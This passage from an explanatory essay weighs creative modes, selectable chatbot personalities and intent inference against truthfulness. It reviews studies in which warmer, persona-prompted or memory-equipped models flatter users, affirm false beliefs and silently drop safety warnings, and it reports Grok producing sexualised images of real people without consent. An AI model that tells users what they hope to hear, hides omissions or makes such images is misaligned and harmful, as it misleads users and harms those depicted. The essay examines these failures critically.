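| Switch, often left on creative | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Inference, leaning towards fact | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| Switch, often left on precise | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Inference, leaning towards fiction | 50 | 40 | 32 |

With the same 5% error rate, users believe anywhere from five to 32 false answers. The default matters as much as the choice of design here, because it determines which kind of error is more common.

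The 5% is also an average over very different people. A novelist who needs to change the switch for only 2% of requests, and forgets a quarter of the time, would have it set wrong for 0.5% of requests. A teacher who alternates between writing stories and checking facts might need to change it for half of all requests and, forgetting just as often, would have it set wrong for 12.5%. If the other assistant misread 5% of requests from both, the novelist would do better with the switch and the teacher with inference. In practice, the misreadings would fall mostly on people who write short or ambiguous requests, or whose history suggests the wrong intent.

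Errors with a switch also tend to come in runs. If the lawyer leaves creative mode on and asks ten questions in one morning, all ten answers are suspect, and later ones may build on a case that the assistant invented in the first. That could do more damage than ten misreadings scattered over a month. But once she notices the setting, she can correct it with one click and knows which answers to check again. If an assistant without a switch misreads her, she can rephrase the request, but she may not know why the answer went wrong or which earlier answers have the same fault.

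## Do selectable personalities make answers less truthful?

A ChatGPT personality carries over to every chat, so users can easily forget that they chose one. This does little harm if the personality changes only the tone. But if it also makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with false claims, users may get worse answers on subjects they weren't thinking about when they chose it.

*These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) lists ChatGPT's personalities as of October: a default and six alternatives, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. An earlier list in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* also had Nerdy, which OpenAI has since dropped. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant has Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Sassy uses sarcasm and censored profanity, so Amazon requires extra security checks to turn it on and doesn't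 offer it when its children's service is active. Each Alexa+ style applies to a single device.

Anthropic announced in *Styles are moving to skills* that it would remove Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles, and then the styles menu itself. Styles that users wrote become "skills", which stay off until the user enables them. To apply one in a conversation, the user types a command such as "/concise-pirate-style". This makes it harder to carry a style into a later conversation by accident.

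### What the companies promise

OpenAI says a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. Amazon likewise says its styles change Alexa's tone but not its capabilities. Neither company quite promises equal accuracy. A model can get the same exam score under two personalities and still give in more readily under one when a user insists on something false. Komando goes further than OpenAI and tells readers that the settings change "the tone, not the accuracy".

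OpenAI's descriptions suggest that personalities affect content as well as tone. Candid answers point out risks and gaps in a plan, Friendly answers may include a clarifying question, and Efficient answers occasionally include citations for factual claims. Someone who asks whether to leave their job could get different warnings depending on the personality they selected.

The sample replies that OpenAI publishes also differ in substance. When a user asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the default reply begins "Technically… maybe", while Candid's short answer is "not really". All seven versions agree that some ants farm fungi, but only Quirky adds that ants were doing it "while dinosaurs were still wandering around". This is probably wrong, since biologists generally date ant farming to about the time the dinosaurs died out, or later. A playful style can therefore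 bring in a claim that a plainer answer would leave out, though one example isn't enough to conclude that Quirky makes more mistakes than the others.

OpenAI doesn't apply ChatGPT's selectable personalities to the style of emails, code, résumés or social media posts that a user asks it to write, so a user who selects the Cynical personality shouldn't get a sarcastic job application.

### Training models to be warmer

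In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether changing a model's tone affects its accuracy. They trained five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters) to reply more warmly, then compared each with its original version.

The training material came from 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each reply with more empathy, informality and validation, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned the five models, continuing their training on this small set of rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

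The researchers then asked both versions of each model 500 questions on general knowledge, 500 on common misconceptions, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

The warm models made more errors on every question set, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After controlling for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the average increase at 7.43 points, or about seven more wrong answers per hundred. For comparison, GPT-5's fast model also gave about seven more wrong answers per hundred than its thinking model on OpenAI's SimpleQA test, though the questions were different.

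Many of the warm models' errors involved affirming a false idea. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's short summary of the same research, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify it as a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

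Ibrahim and colleagues also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes. In other versions the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
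|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is worrying because sad users may be more likely to want a warm assistant and less able to check what it says.

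The paper's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 percentage points, without explaining it. The averages pass 10 only when the user is sad or states a false belief, and none comes near 30. But they combine five models and four sets of questions, and the effect varied considerably between them. The higher figures therefore probably come from particular combinations, such as one vulnerable model answering a user who is both upset and mistaken. Seven points is the better estimate for an ordinary question.

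### Was warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

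As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from three points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the question. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm versions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Training on rewritten replies was therefore not enough to cause the warm versions' extra errors. The cold and warm styles may have differed in more than warmth, as the researchers acknowledge, and answering directly could itself improve accuracy.

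Another possibility is that the rewriting changed the facts slightly. GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while making them kinder, in which case the models learned from replies that were a little less accurate as well as warmer. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so they could have missed this. It would still matter to a company that produces training data the same way, but the problem would be easier to fix.

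The standard tests missed most of the loss in accuracy. A company that ran only those tests could honestly report that its friendly model was as capable as the ordinary one, even though the friendly model gave users more wrong answers.

### Warmth from instructions alone

Products don't necessarily fine-tune a separate model for each personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm settings probably extend its custom instructions, which would mean the settings work by adding text to the prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested this approach, giving three of the original models a system prompt with the warmth instructions they had used in the rewriting.

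Prompting a model to adopt a personality also often lowered accuracy, but by less than training did, and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model, came when the user stated a false belief. A typical user of a prompted personality would probably see a much smaller effect than these worst cases. Since prompting involves no training, the result also makes it less likely that faulty training data explains everything.

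Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used only system prompts, on a newer model called GPT-5.4-mini. They wrote three personas and compared them with the model's ordinary behaviour:

- The objective persona put accuracy above agreement and kept to its answer unless the user gave a good reason to change it, while remaining respectful.
- The soft-sycophantic persona acknowledged the user's perspective before raising concerns and disagreed very gently, but could still point out mistakes.
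- The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement first, even at the expense of the facts.

The researchers ran a broad knowledge test in which the user expressed no opinion, and a version of a misconceptions test in which the user repeatedly argued for a different answer.

| Persona | Correct on the knowledge test | Correct after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
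| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The hard persona's result isn't surprising, since its prompt told it to give way, and no company is likely to sell such a personality. The soft persona is more informative because its instructions could pass for those of a supportive assistant. Its accuracy under pressure was 15 points lower than the ordinary model's, even though it did just as well on the knowledge test. The objective persona scored 22 points higher than the ordinary model.

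Milder pressure had a smaller effect. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the share of correct answers that became incorrect ranged from 3.0% for the objective persona to 9.7% for the hard persona. When the user only questioned the answer, the share ranged from 4.2% to 15.4%. So a personality may make a large difference to users who argue but little difference to those who accept the first reply. People presumably argue most when they already believe something, which is when an agreeable assistant can do the most harm.

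### Why a personality can also reduce sycophancy

A third study at first seems to contradict the other two. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas each. Each persona briefly described a character's background, job and manner, and the characters ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. To measure how agreeable each persona was, the researchers had the models fill in a 40-item personality questionnaire in character. They then presented 4,950 opinions on topics such as ethics and politics, in the form "Don't you agree?", and scored each reply from 0 for disagreement to 1 for agreement.

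In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users significantly more often. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87 out of a possible 1. But in all nine models, the average persona agreed with users less than the generic assistant did. Llama's score fell from 0.36 as a generic assistant to 0.05 with the average persona, and Mistral's fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

In none of the nine models did more than 5% of personas score clearly above the default, so even among the agreeable characters, most were no more sycophantic than the generic assistant. The averages were therefore not hiding a widespread increase among agreeable characters behind lower scores from disagreeable ones. Among the other four models, Gemma 3 1B was the main exception; its score rose from 0.37 to 0.59.

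Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model a basis for its answers other than the user's opinion. This seems plausible, since a sceptical accountant in a role-play has views of their own, whereas a generic assistant has mostly learned to be helpful. Part of the effect could also come from the scoring, which looked for keywords and may have been less accurate for in-character replies than for ordinary ones.

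The finding has limited bearing on ChatGPT's menu. Friendly and Candid are reply styles without a biography, so they may not provide the same anchor. Shah and colleagues also measured agreement with opinions, and calling a user's political view reasonable isn't a factual error. The largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters. The paper also shows signs of haste. Its abstract gives a largest effect size of 2.33, for SmolLM3, but its tables give 0.46 for that model and no more than 1.28 for any other.

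Even so, the study shows that the default is not neutral. Naveed and Fain found the same with GPT-5.4-mini. With no persona, it agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time, on tests where an unbiased model would score about 50%. An assistant without selectable personalities still has a personality that the company chose. Removing the menu would stop people from picking a less sycophantic style as well as a more sycophantic one.

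### Do people choose the accurate personality?

A more truthful setting helps only if people use it. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four versions, and each person discussed three topics with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People rated the objective persona lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model, which scored highest on both.

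The sycophantic personas did no better than the ordinary model on any of these measures. Making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable reduced its accuracy without raising approval, which should interest companies that hope to please people with a friendlier style.

The objective persona may have made some participants less confident of their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary model, though the difference was of borderline significance after correction for the number of tests. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions.

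In a separate study, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, and those with the ordinary model added about nine. The final emails were no better or worse. Most people can write a competent complaint without much help, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

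These results don't mean that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the topics people discussed had no correct answer. They also couldn't separate disagreement from the way the persona expressed it. People may have disliked a brusque manner but not minded being told they were wrong. If so, an assistant that was warm in tone and firm on facts might score well on both accuracy and approval. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on such examples, including replies from skilled therapists.

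Being assigned a personality at random also differs from choosing one. Someone who selects Candid has asked for criticism and may take it better than a participant who was assigned Candid. But a user who tries several personalities and keeps the most pleasant one will probably not end up with the one that contradicts them most. Komando noticed the same risk, arguing that a compliment in the first line makes people read the rest of a critique more kindly. She recommends Candid with warmth set to "Less" for work.

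None of the three studies tested the personalities that OpenAI or Amazon offer, so any comparison between Friendly and the soft-sycophantic persona, or between Candid and the objective one, is a guess based on their descriptions. OpenAI may have written or trained Friendly to stay firm on facts. Shah and colleagues recommend adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable personas.

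Researchers could run a simple, direct test by asking ChatGPT the same factual questions under all seven settings, first plainly and then as a user who is sad or insists on a wrong answer. They would need accounts with no saved memories or custom instructions, since these can weaken the selected personality.

### Does a label make invention honest?

A user who selects Friendly doesn't want false medical advice, but one who selects a creative mode may well want the assistant to make things up. There is a reasonable argument that doing so isn't dishonest. Deceiving someone means presenting a falsehood as true to a person who doesn't know better. A novelist who invents Captain Hale's last speech deceives nobody, because readers know it is fiction. On this argument, the "creative" label gives users the same knowledge about a speech the assistant invents.

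The premise about deceit seems right, and developers rely on something like it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude puts forward as true. Role-play and persuasive writing that the user has asked for don't count as lying. Without a rule like this, an assistant could not write a villain's dialogue.

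The premise about the label is much weaker. The lawyer who left creative mode on after writing her play knew on Sunday that the assistant might invent things, but the argument requires her to know it when she reads Monday's answer. She has forgotten that the mode is on, so only the software's records show that the case might be fiction. The example doesn't refute the premise about deceit, which excuses invention only when both sides are aware of it. But the lawyer was unaware, so that premise no longer excuses the assistant.

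The lawyer agreed to invention in her play but not in her legal research, and a setting that stays on treats her as having agreed to both. A defender of the mode could reply that she chose the setting and is responsible for remembering it, just as someone who buys a novel can't complain that it is untrue. But someone who buys a novel accepts invention only in that book, not in whatever they read next.

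Anthropic's distinction depends on the kind of statement the lawyer asked for. A request for a case to support a client's argument calls for a sincere answer, whichever mode she has selected. OpenAI's rule that users must explicitly ask for a different factual stance supports the same conclusion, because the rule is meant to keep the change visible, and a setting she chose the day before is no longer visible. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 Model Spec describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Giving the lawyer an invented case without warning would be untruthful in all three respects.

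Even a user who remembers the setting may not know which parts of a reply are true, because the label applies to the whole reply. Suppose someone asks in creative mode for a story about a real Captain Hale. They know that the dialogue is invented, but they may assume that the ship, the date and the verdict are real, as these often are in historical novels. A short note at the end listing what the assistant made up would help them more than the label.

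The argument fails more completely when the text reaches someone else, because it covers only the assistant and the person who set the mode. For example, the user might email the story to a cousin who is researching the family, and the cousin might copy the verdict into a family tree. If the user passed the story off as history, the user deceived the cousin. If the user had forgotten that it was fiction, nobody meant to deceive anyone, but the cousin still believes something false.

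A printed novel avoids much of this trouble because the words "a novel" are on the cover and go wherever the book goes, whereas a mode's label stays in the menu when the user copies the text elsewhere. An assistant could label the text itself with a heading such as "An imagined account of the trial of Captain Hale", whether the user had set a mode or typed "write me a story". The user could still delete the heading before sending the story on, but would have to do it deliberately.

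## Does inferring what the user wants make answers less truthful?

An assistant with no modes or personalities would still adapt to its users by inferring what each of them wants, and the evidence for that often also shows which answer they are hoping for. Suppose a descendant of Captain Hale spends an hour telling an assistant about the family's campaign to clear his name, and then asks whether Hale was guilty. The conversation makes it clear both that the question is about history and that the user would welcome a "no".

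Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish affective adaptation (tone, empathy, rapport) from epistemic adaptation (what the model asserts and how firmly it maintains it). They argue that an assistant should ideally adapt only the first. For example, it could give the descendant bad news gently without changing the verdict or leaving out evidence.

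### Learning what people hope to hear

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between competing replies. If people tend to choose the reply that agrees with them, a model can get more reward by working out what they believe and agreeing with it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in three collections of such choices. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a collection drawn from five countries, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The researchers conclude that the signal is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. However, in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the gap was larger for invalid moral claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2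 points).

They found a second possible source of sycophancy in the AI judges that can grade replies during training. They asked Claude to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models trained on 20 sets of criteria like this agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The gap is modest, given that the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

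These results explain why a model might favour agreement in general. There is also some evidence that models work out what a particular person wants to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 American students and then had two models explain policies on ten political topics. When a model had a student's conversations, its explanations moved closer to the student's politics only if it could accurately describe those politics. Kelley and Riedl found that, in simulated debates, models conceded more to users whose profiles suggested they would like validation.

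### Conversations, memories and profiles

Jain and colleagues also tested personal advice. They took ten situations from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint of this. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile that the researchers derived from that history.

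| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that this was due to the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile. Inference about the user can't explain all of the increase, because unrelated conversations with no information about the student also raised the rate, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini.

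The profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues was larger and found a smaller effect. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

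Neither study shows how often a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues measured this more directly in *Recalling Too Well* (2026). They simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception and later asked a related question. The model received either the whole earlier conversation or notes that one of three commercial memory products had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 adopted the user's wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly without any history.

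| Earlier conversation supplied as | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral results are startling, but the "correct" answers there reflected a broad consensus about how to behave. The science results matter more for truthfulness, and there memory caused about two extra errors per hundred questions.

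Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to information missing from the notes. A memory product may record that the descendant believes Hale was innocent but drop the assistant's explanation of the evidence against him. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. The researchers reduced sycophancy by also storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or by summarising the whole exchange.

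*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models for sycophancy caused by memory. This doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the test used combinations of memories and questions found by searching for ones that made models fail. It also counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad. Under that rule, a model that failed at random in half its replies would have a failure rate of 87.5%.

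The researchers tried to reduce sycophancy by supplying only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, the average sycophancy rate fell from 88% to 14%. But that setting came close to switching memory off, since the models then failed to use helpful memories properly 97% of the time, up from 20%.

### Short answers and missing warnings

An answer can also mislead without containing anything false. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions with information in memory that made a particular warning important. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to mention carbon monoxide. Two AI judges checked whether each answer included the points that could protect the user or change their decision.

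The experiment varied what else the assistant remembered. In one version, the user had said they preferred short, simple answers. In another, the memory described the user as anxious and bad with numbers. In a third, the assistant had itself written a similar note after an unrelated chat.

| Model | Answers missing a critical point, neutral memory | Stated wish for short answers (points) | Stated trait (points) | Inferred trait (points) |
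|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | +47 | +10 | +14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | +15 | +12 | +7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | +17 | +6 | +7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | +10 | +7 | +5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | +7 | +3 | +3 |

Chance could explain GPT-6 Luna's results for the stated and inferred traits, as well as GLM's result for the stated trait. Some of the apparent effect of the inferred trait may come from having had any earlier chat. When Cahyono compared the same earlier chat with and without the revealing remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase with the remark.

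The preference for short answers clearly affected all five models. Of the answers that dropped a critical point under this preference, between 78% and 96% gave no sign that anything was missing. A short answer can still include such a point, as one 23-word answer from Gemini did when it kept the warning about the generator's distance from the house. Someone who asks for short answers while choosing a film has presumably not agreed to go without safety warnings, just as the lawyer did not agree to invented cases by writing a play.

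### Which users get worse answers

Assistants also form impressions of a user's education and background. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. Claude answered 95.6% of science questions correctly with no biography, 92.9% for an Iranian man with a good education, and 79.8% for one with little education. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 93.6% for the less educated man. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time for foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% with no biography, and some of its replies mimicked broken English.

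Those models are long out of date, and the biographies were close to caricature, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. The biographies also described the user explicitly, so the model had little to infer.

Later research tested subtler cues. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations from 1,396 people before factual questions whose answers should not have depended on who was asking. Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the medical questions. On politically charged facts, the models gave more conservative answers to older users and more liberal answers to younger ones. The researchers measured consistency, not accuracy, but if a yes-or-no question has one right answer, the group that gets it less often is worse informed. For medicine and law, they chose the questions on which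 each model's answers were least certain, so the differences would probably be smaller on easier questions.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions from a broad knowledge test that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in Singaporean or African American English, which lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the loss, because random variation in a model's answers can only lower the dialect scores, but average accuracy also fell on the full set. The models were small or fairly old, and they may have had trouble understanding the wording rather than inferred anything about the user.

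The most recent test, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), is similarly ambiguous. It gave 34 openly available models writing requests at different levels of English. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but weaker organisation and vocabulary in a request led to weaker writing in the reply. A one-point improvement on one of the four-point fluency scales raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. This effect is small and concerns writing quality, not factual accuracy. So there is decent evidence that wording and background still affect the answers people get, but not that current leading models give less educated users more false answers.

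### Confusing fact with fiction

An assistant without a creative/precise switch might also make up a trial when answering a historian, or interrupt a novelist to say that a fictional captain was never tried. No published study seems to measure how often either error happens, although several measure related behavior.

Requests for fiction are common enough for the distinction to matter. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found them in 34% of about 573,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used a model to identify these conversations, and when they checked, 97% of those it had labelled as fiction were labelled correctly. This suggests that models can usually recognise a request for a story. But the model could read up to three exchanges, whereas an assistant has to respond to the first message, and the 97% doesn't account for requests for fiction that the model missed.

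Needless correction seems rare when the user supplies the made-up material. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned true, fictional and counterfactual data into prose. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the data, the prose scored only 0.03 lower for fictional data than for true data, and only 0.05 lower for counterfactual data. A user who asks for a story about Captain Hale supplies far less material, so the model has to fill in the rest. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that a model trained to write novels sometimes put real historical figures into historical fiction where they served no purpose, but gives no count.

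*Beyond Facts* (2025) tests whether replies to factual questions and creative writing requests meet all the constraints in the request. It scores the two kinds separately, so a model could do well on both and still mistake one kind of request for the other when the wording is ambiguous.

### Can inference protect the truth?

An assistant that recognised a sincere question could protect the lawyer who left creative mode on, or someone who asks about a drug dose while a playful personality is still selected. OpenAI relied on a similar idea when it moved distressed users to a different model.

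None of the experiments above tests this directly, which would require leaving an unsuitable setting on and then asking a medical or legal question. The indirect evidence is mixed.

The best evidence comes from Kelley and Riedl, who tested nine models with and without an invented user profile. When people asked for personal advice, models with a profile gave warmer and more hedged replies, but were also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. An AI judge found the personalised reply more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. On factual questions, profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy. In debates, however, models with a profile were more open to the user's position.

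A reply that questions the user can still be wrong. Blaming someone's difficulties on their personality can be as mistaken as flattering them. The study's findings also seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues. Both studies used stories from the same Reddit forum, but Kelley and Riedl found that profiles did not change how models assigned blame. This is probably because Kelley and Riedl drew their profiles at random and didn't tell the models to use them, while the students' profiles in Jain and colleagues' study came from their own chats and were accompanied by a prompt to personalise.

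Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no sign that profiles did less damage when more was at stake. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.99 points for high-stakes claims and 6.94 for medium-stakes ones. Health questions had the lowest average failure rate in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, but it was still 89%.

Inference about the task can help if it is kept separate from inference about the person. Cahyono had models first list the points that the user must know, without seeing the notes about the user's preferences, and then write the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than a one-line instruction not to omit it. The instruction mostly added a statement that something had been left out. Memory can also correct errors, since a system that follows its users will be right more often when they are right. Bensal and colleagues found that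 on science questions where the model had been wrong and the stored belief was right, memory products led the model to the correct answer 38% to 43% of the time.

### Comparing inference with chosen personalities

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm added 7.43 points to their error rate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile added 6.97 points on their measure. These similar figures aren't comparable, because the first measures wrong answers to ordinary knowledge questions by five specially trained models, and the second measures unchallenged claims in messages written to provoke agreement. It is also not possible to subtract the effect of the soft-sycophantic persona from that of a memory profile, because the models, the questions and the amount of pressure from the user all differed.

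Comparisons within a single study are safer. Cahyono used the same models and questions throughout, and the description of an anxious user did about as much harm when the user supplied it as when the model inferred it. The stated wish for short answers did more harm than either in all five models. That wish is closer to ChatGPT's Efficient personality than to an inference, since the user asks once and it applies everywhere. On this evidence, the content of a user description or preference matters more than whether the user stated it. But the study tested omissions, so it is weak evidence about whether an assistant would tell Hale's descendant that Hale was guilty.

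## Which design is easier to misuse?

The lawyer who left creative mode on and the descendant who hoped that Captain Hale was innocent were both honest with the assistant, but some users aren't. Someone who wants to break into a company's network can select an "expert" mode as easily as the engineer who defends it, and a thirteen-year-old can type an adult's date of birth. Because lying this way is so easy, the company that runs the assistant learns little from what a user selects or enters unless it checks.

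Choosing an expert mode can even be slight evidence that a user means harm. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 100,000 users want to do harm. Half of those 100 select the expert mode because it relaxes the rules, while only 5% of the other users select it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The mode then has 50 harmful users and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 1% of the people who get the relaxed rules mean harm, compared with 0.1% of all users.

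People can also lie to an assistant that infers intent, by describing a job, novel or coursework that doesn't exist. This takes more effort than selecting a mode from a menu, because the story has to fit the rest of the conversation, and it may not work. But a user who fails can usually reword the request and try again, whereas a menu has a fixed number of options.

### What Grok's "spicy" setting did

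xAI offered an unusually blunt permissive mode in August 2025. Its image tool, Grok Imagine, let paying users make a picture from a written description and turn it into a short video with one of four presets: custom, normal, fun and spicy. The Independent described a test in which a reporter from the technology site The Verge asked for a picture of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival, then chose "spicy". The resulting video showed the singer undressing, although the written description had not mentioned nudity. Common Dreams quoted the reporter as saying that the age check appeared only once and asked for no proof.

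In this test, the harmful part came from the setting itself. A user who took "spicy" to mean flirtatious could have accidentally made a fake nude video of a real person. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other consumer groups asked for an investigation the same month.

The larger scandal came a few months later and involved a different feature. xAI reportedly updated Grok in December 2025 to allow image editing. According to The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026), people on the social network X then began using Grok to remove clothing from pictures of women and children. Computer Weekly reported on a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About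 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. These figures don't show how many images were abusive, because "minimal attire" can include swimwear and the study could not establish who had consented.

In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop and linked the scandal to its "spicy mode". The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* argues that xAI had used the mode as a selling point and that the spread of non-consensual images was an unsurprising result. This is a fair criticism of xAI's priorities, but a less convincing explanation of how people made the images. The news reports describe users asking Grok in ordinary words to alter existing photographs, and don't suggest that anyone had to select "spicy" first.

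If xAI had removed the preset in August, it would have prevented videos like the one of Swift but probably not the edited photographs. Both seem to have been possible because Grok could produce sexualised pictures of real people and had no effective check on whether those people agreed.

A better guess about the user would not have provided that check. Adults can reasonably use a mode such as "spicy" to say they want to see explicit material, but even an honest user can't consent on behalf of the person in the photograph.

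X said in January that Grok would stop undressing images of real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still generated sexualised images when users had said that the subjects did not consent. The article does not make clear who ran the tests or when. If the findings are right, faulty inference was not the problem, because users had told Grok there was no consent.

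Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom later narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, which include preventing intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no findings yet on whether X broke the law.

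### The European ban

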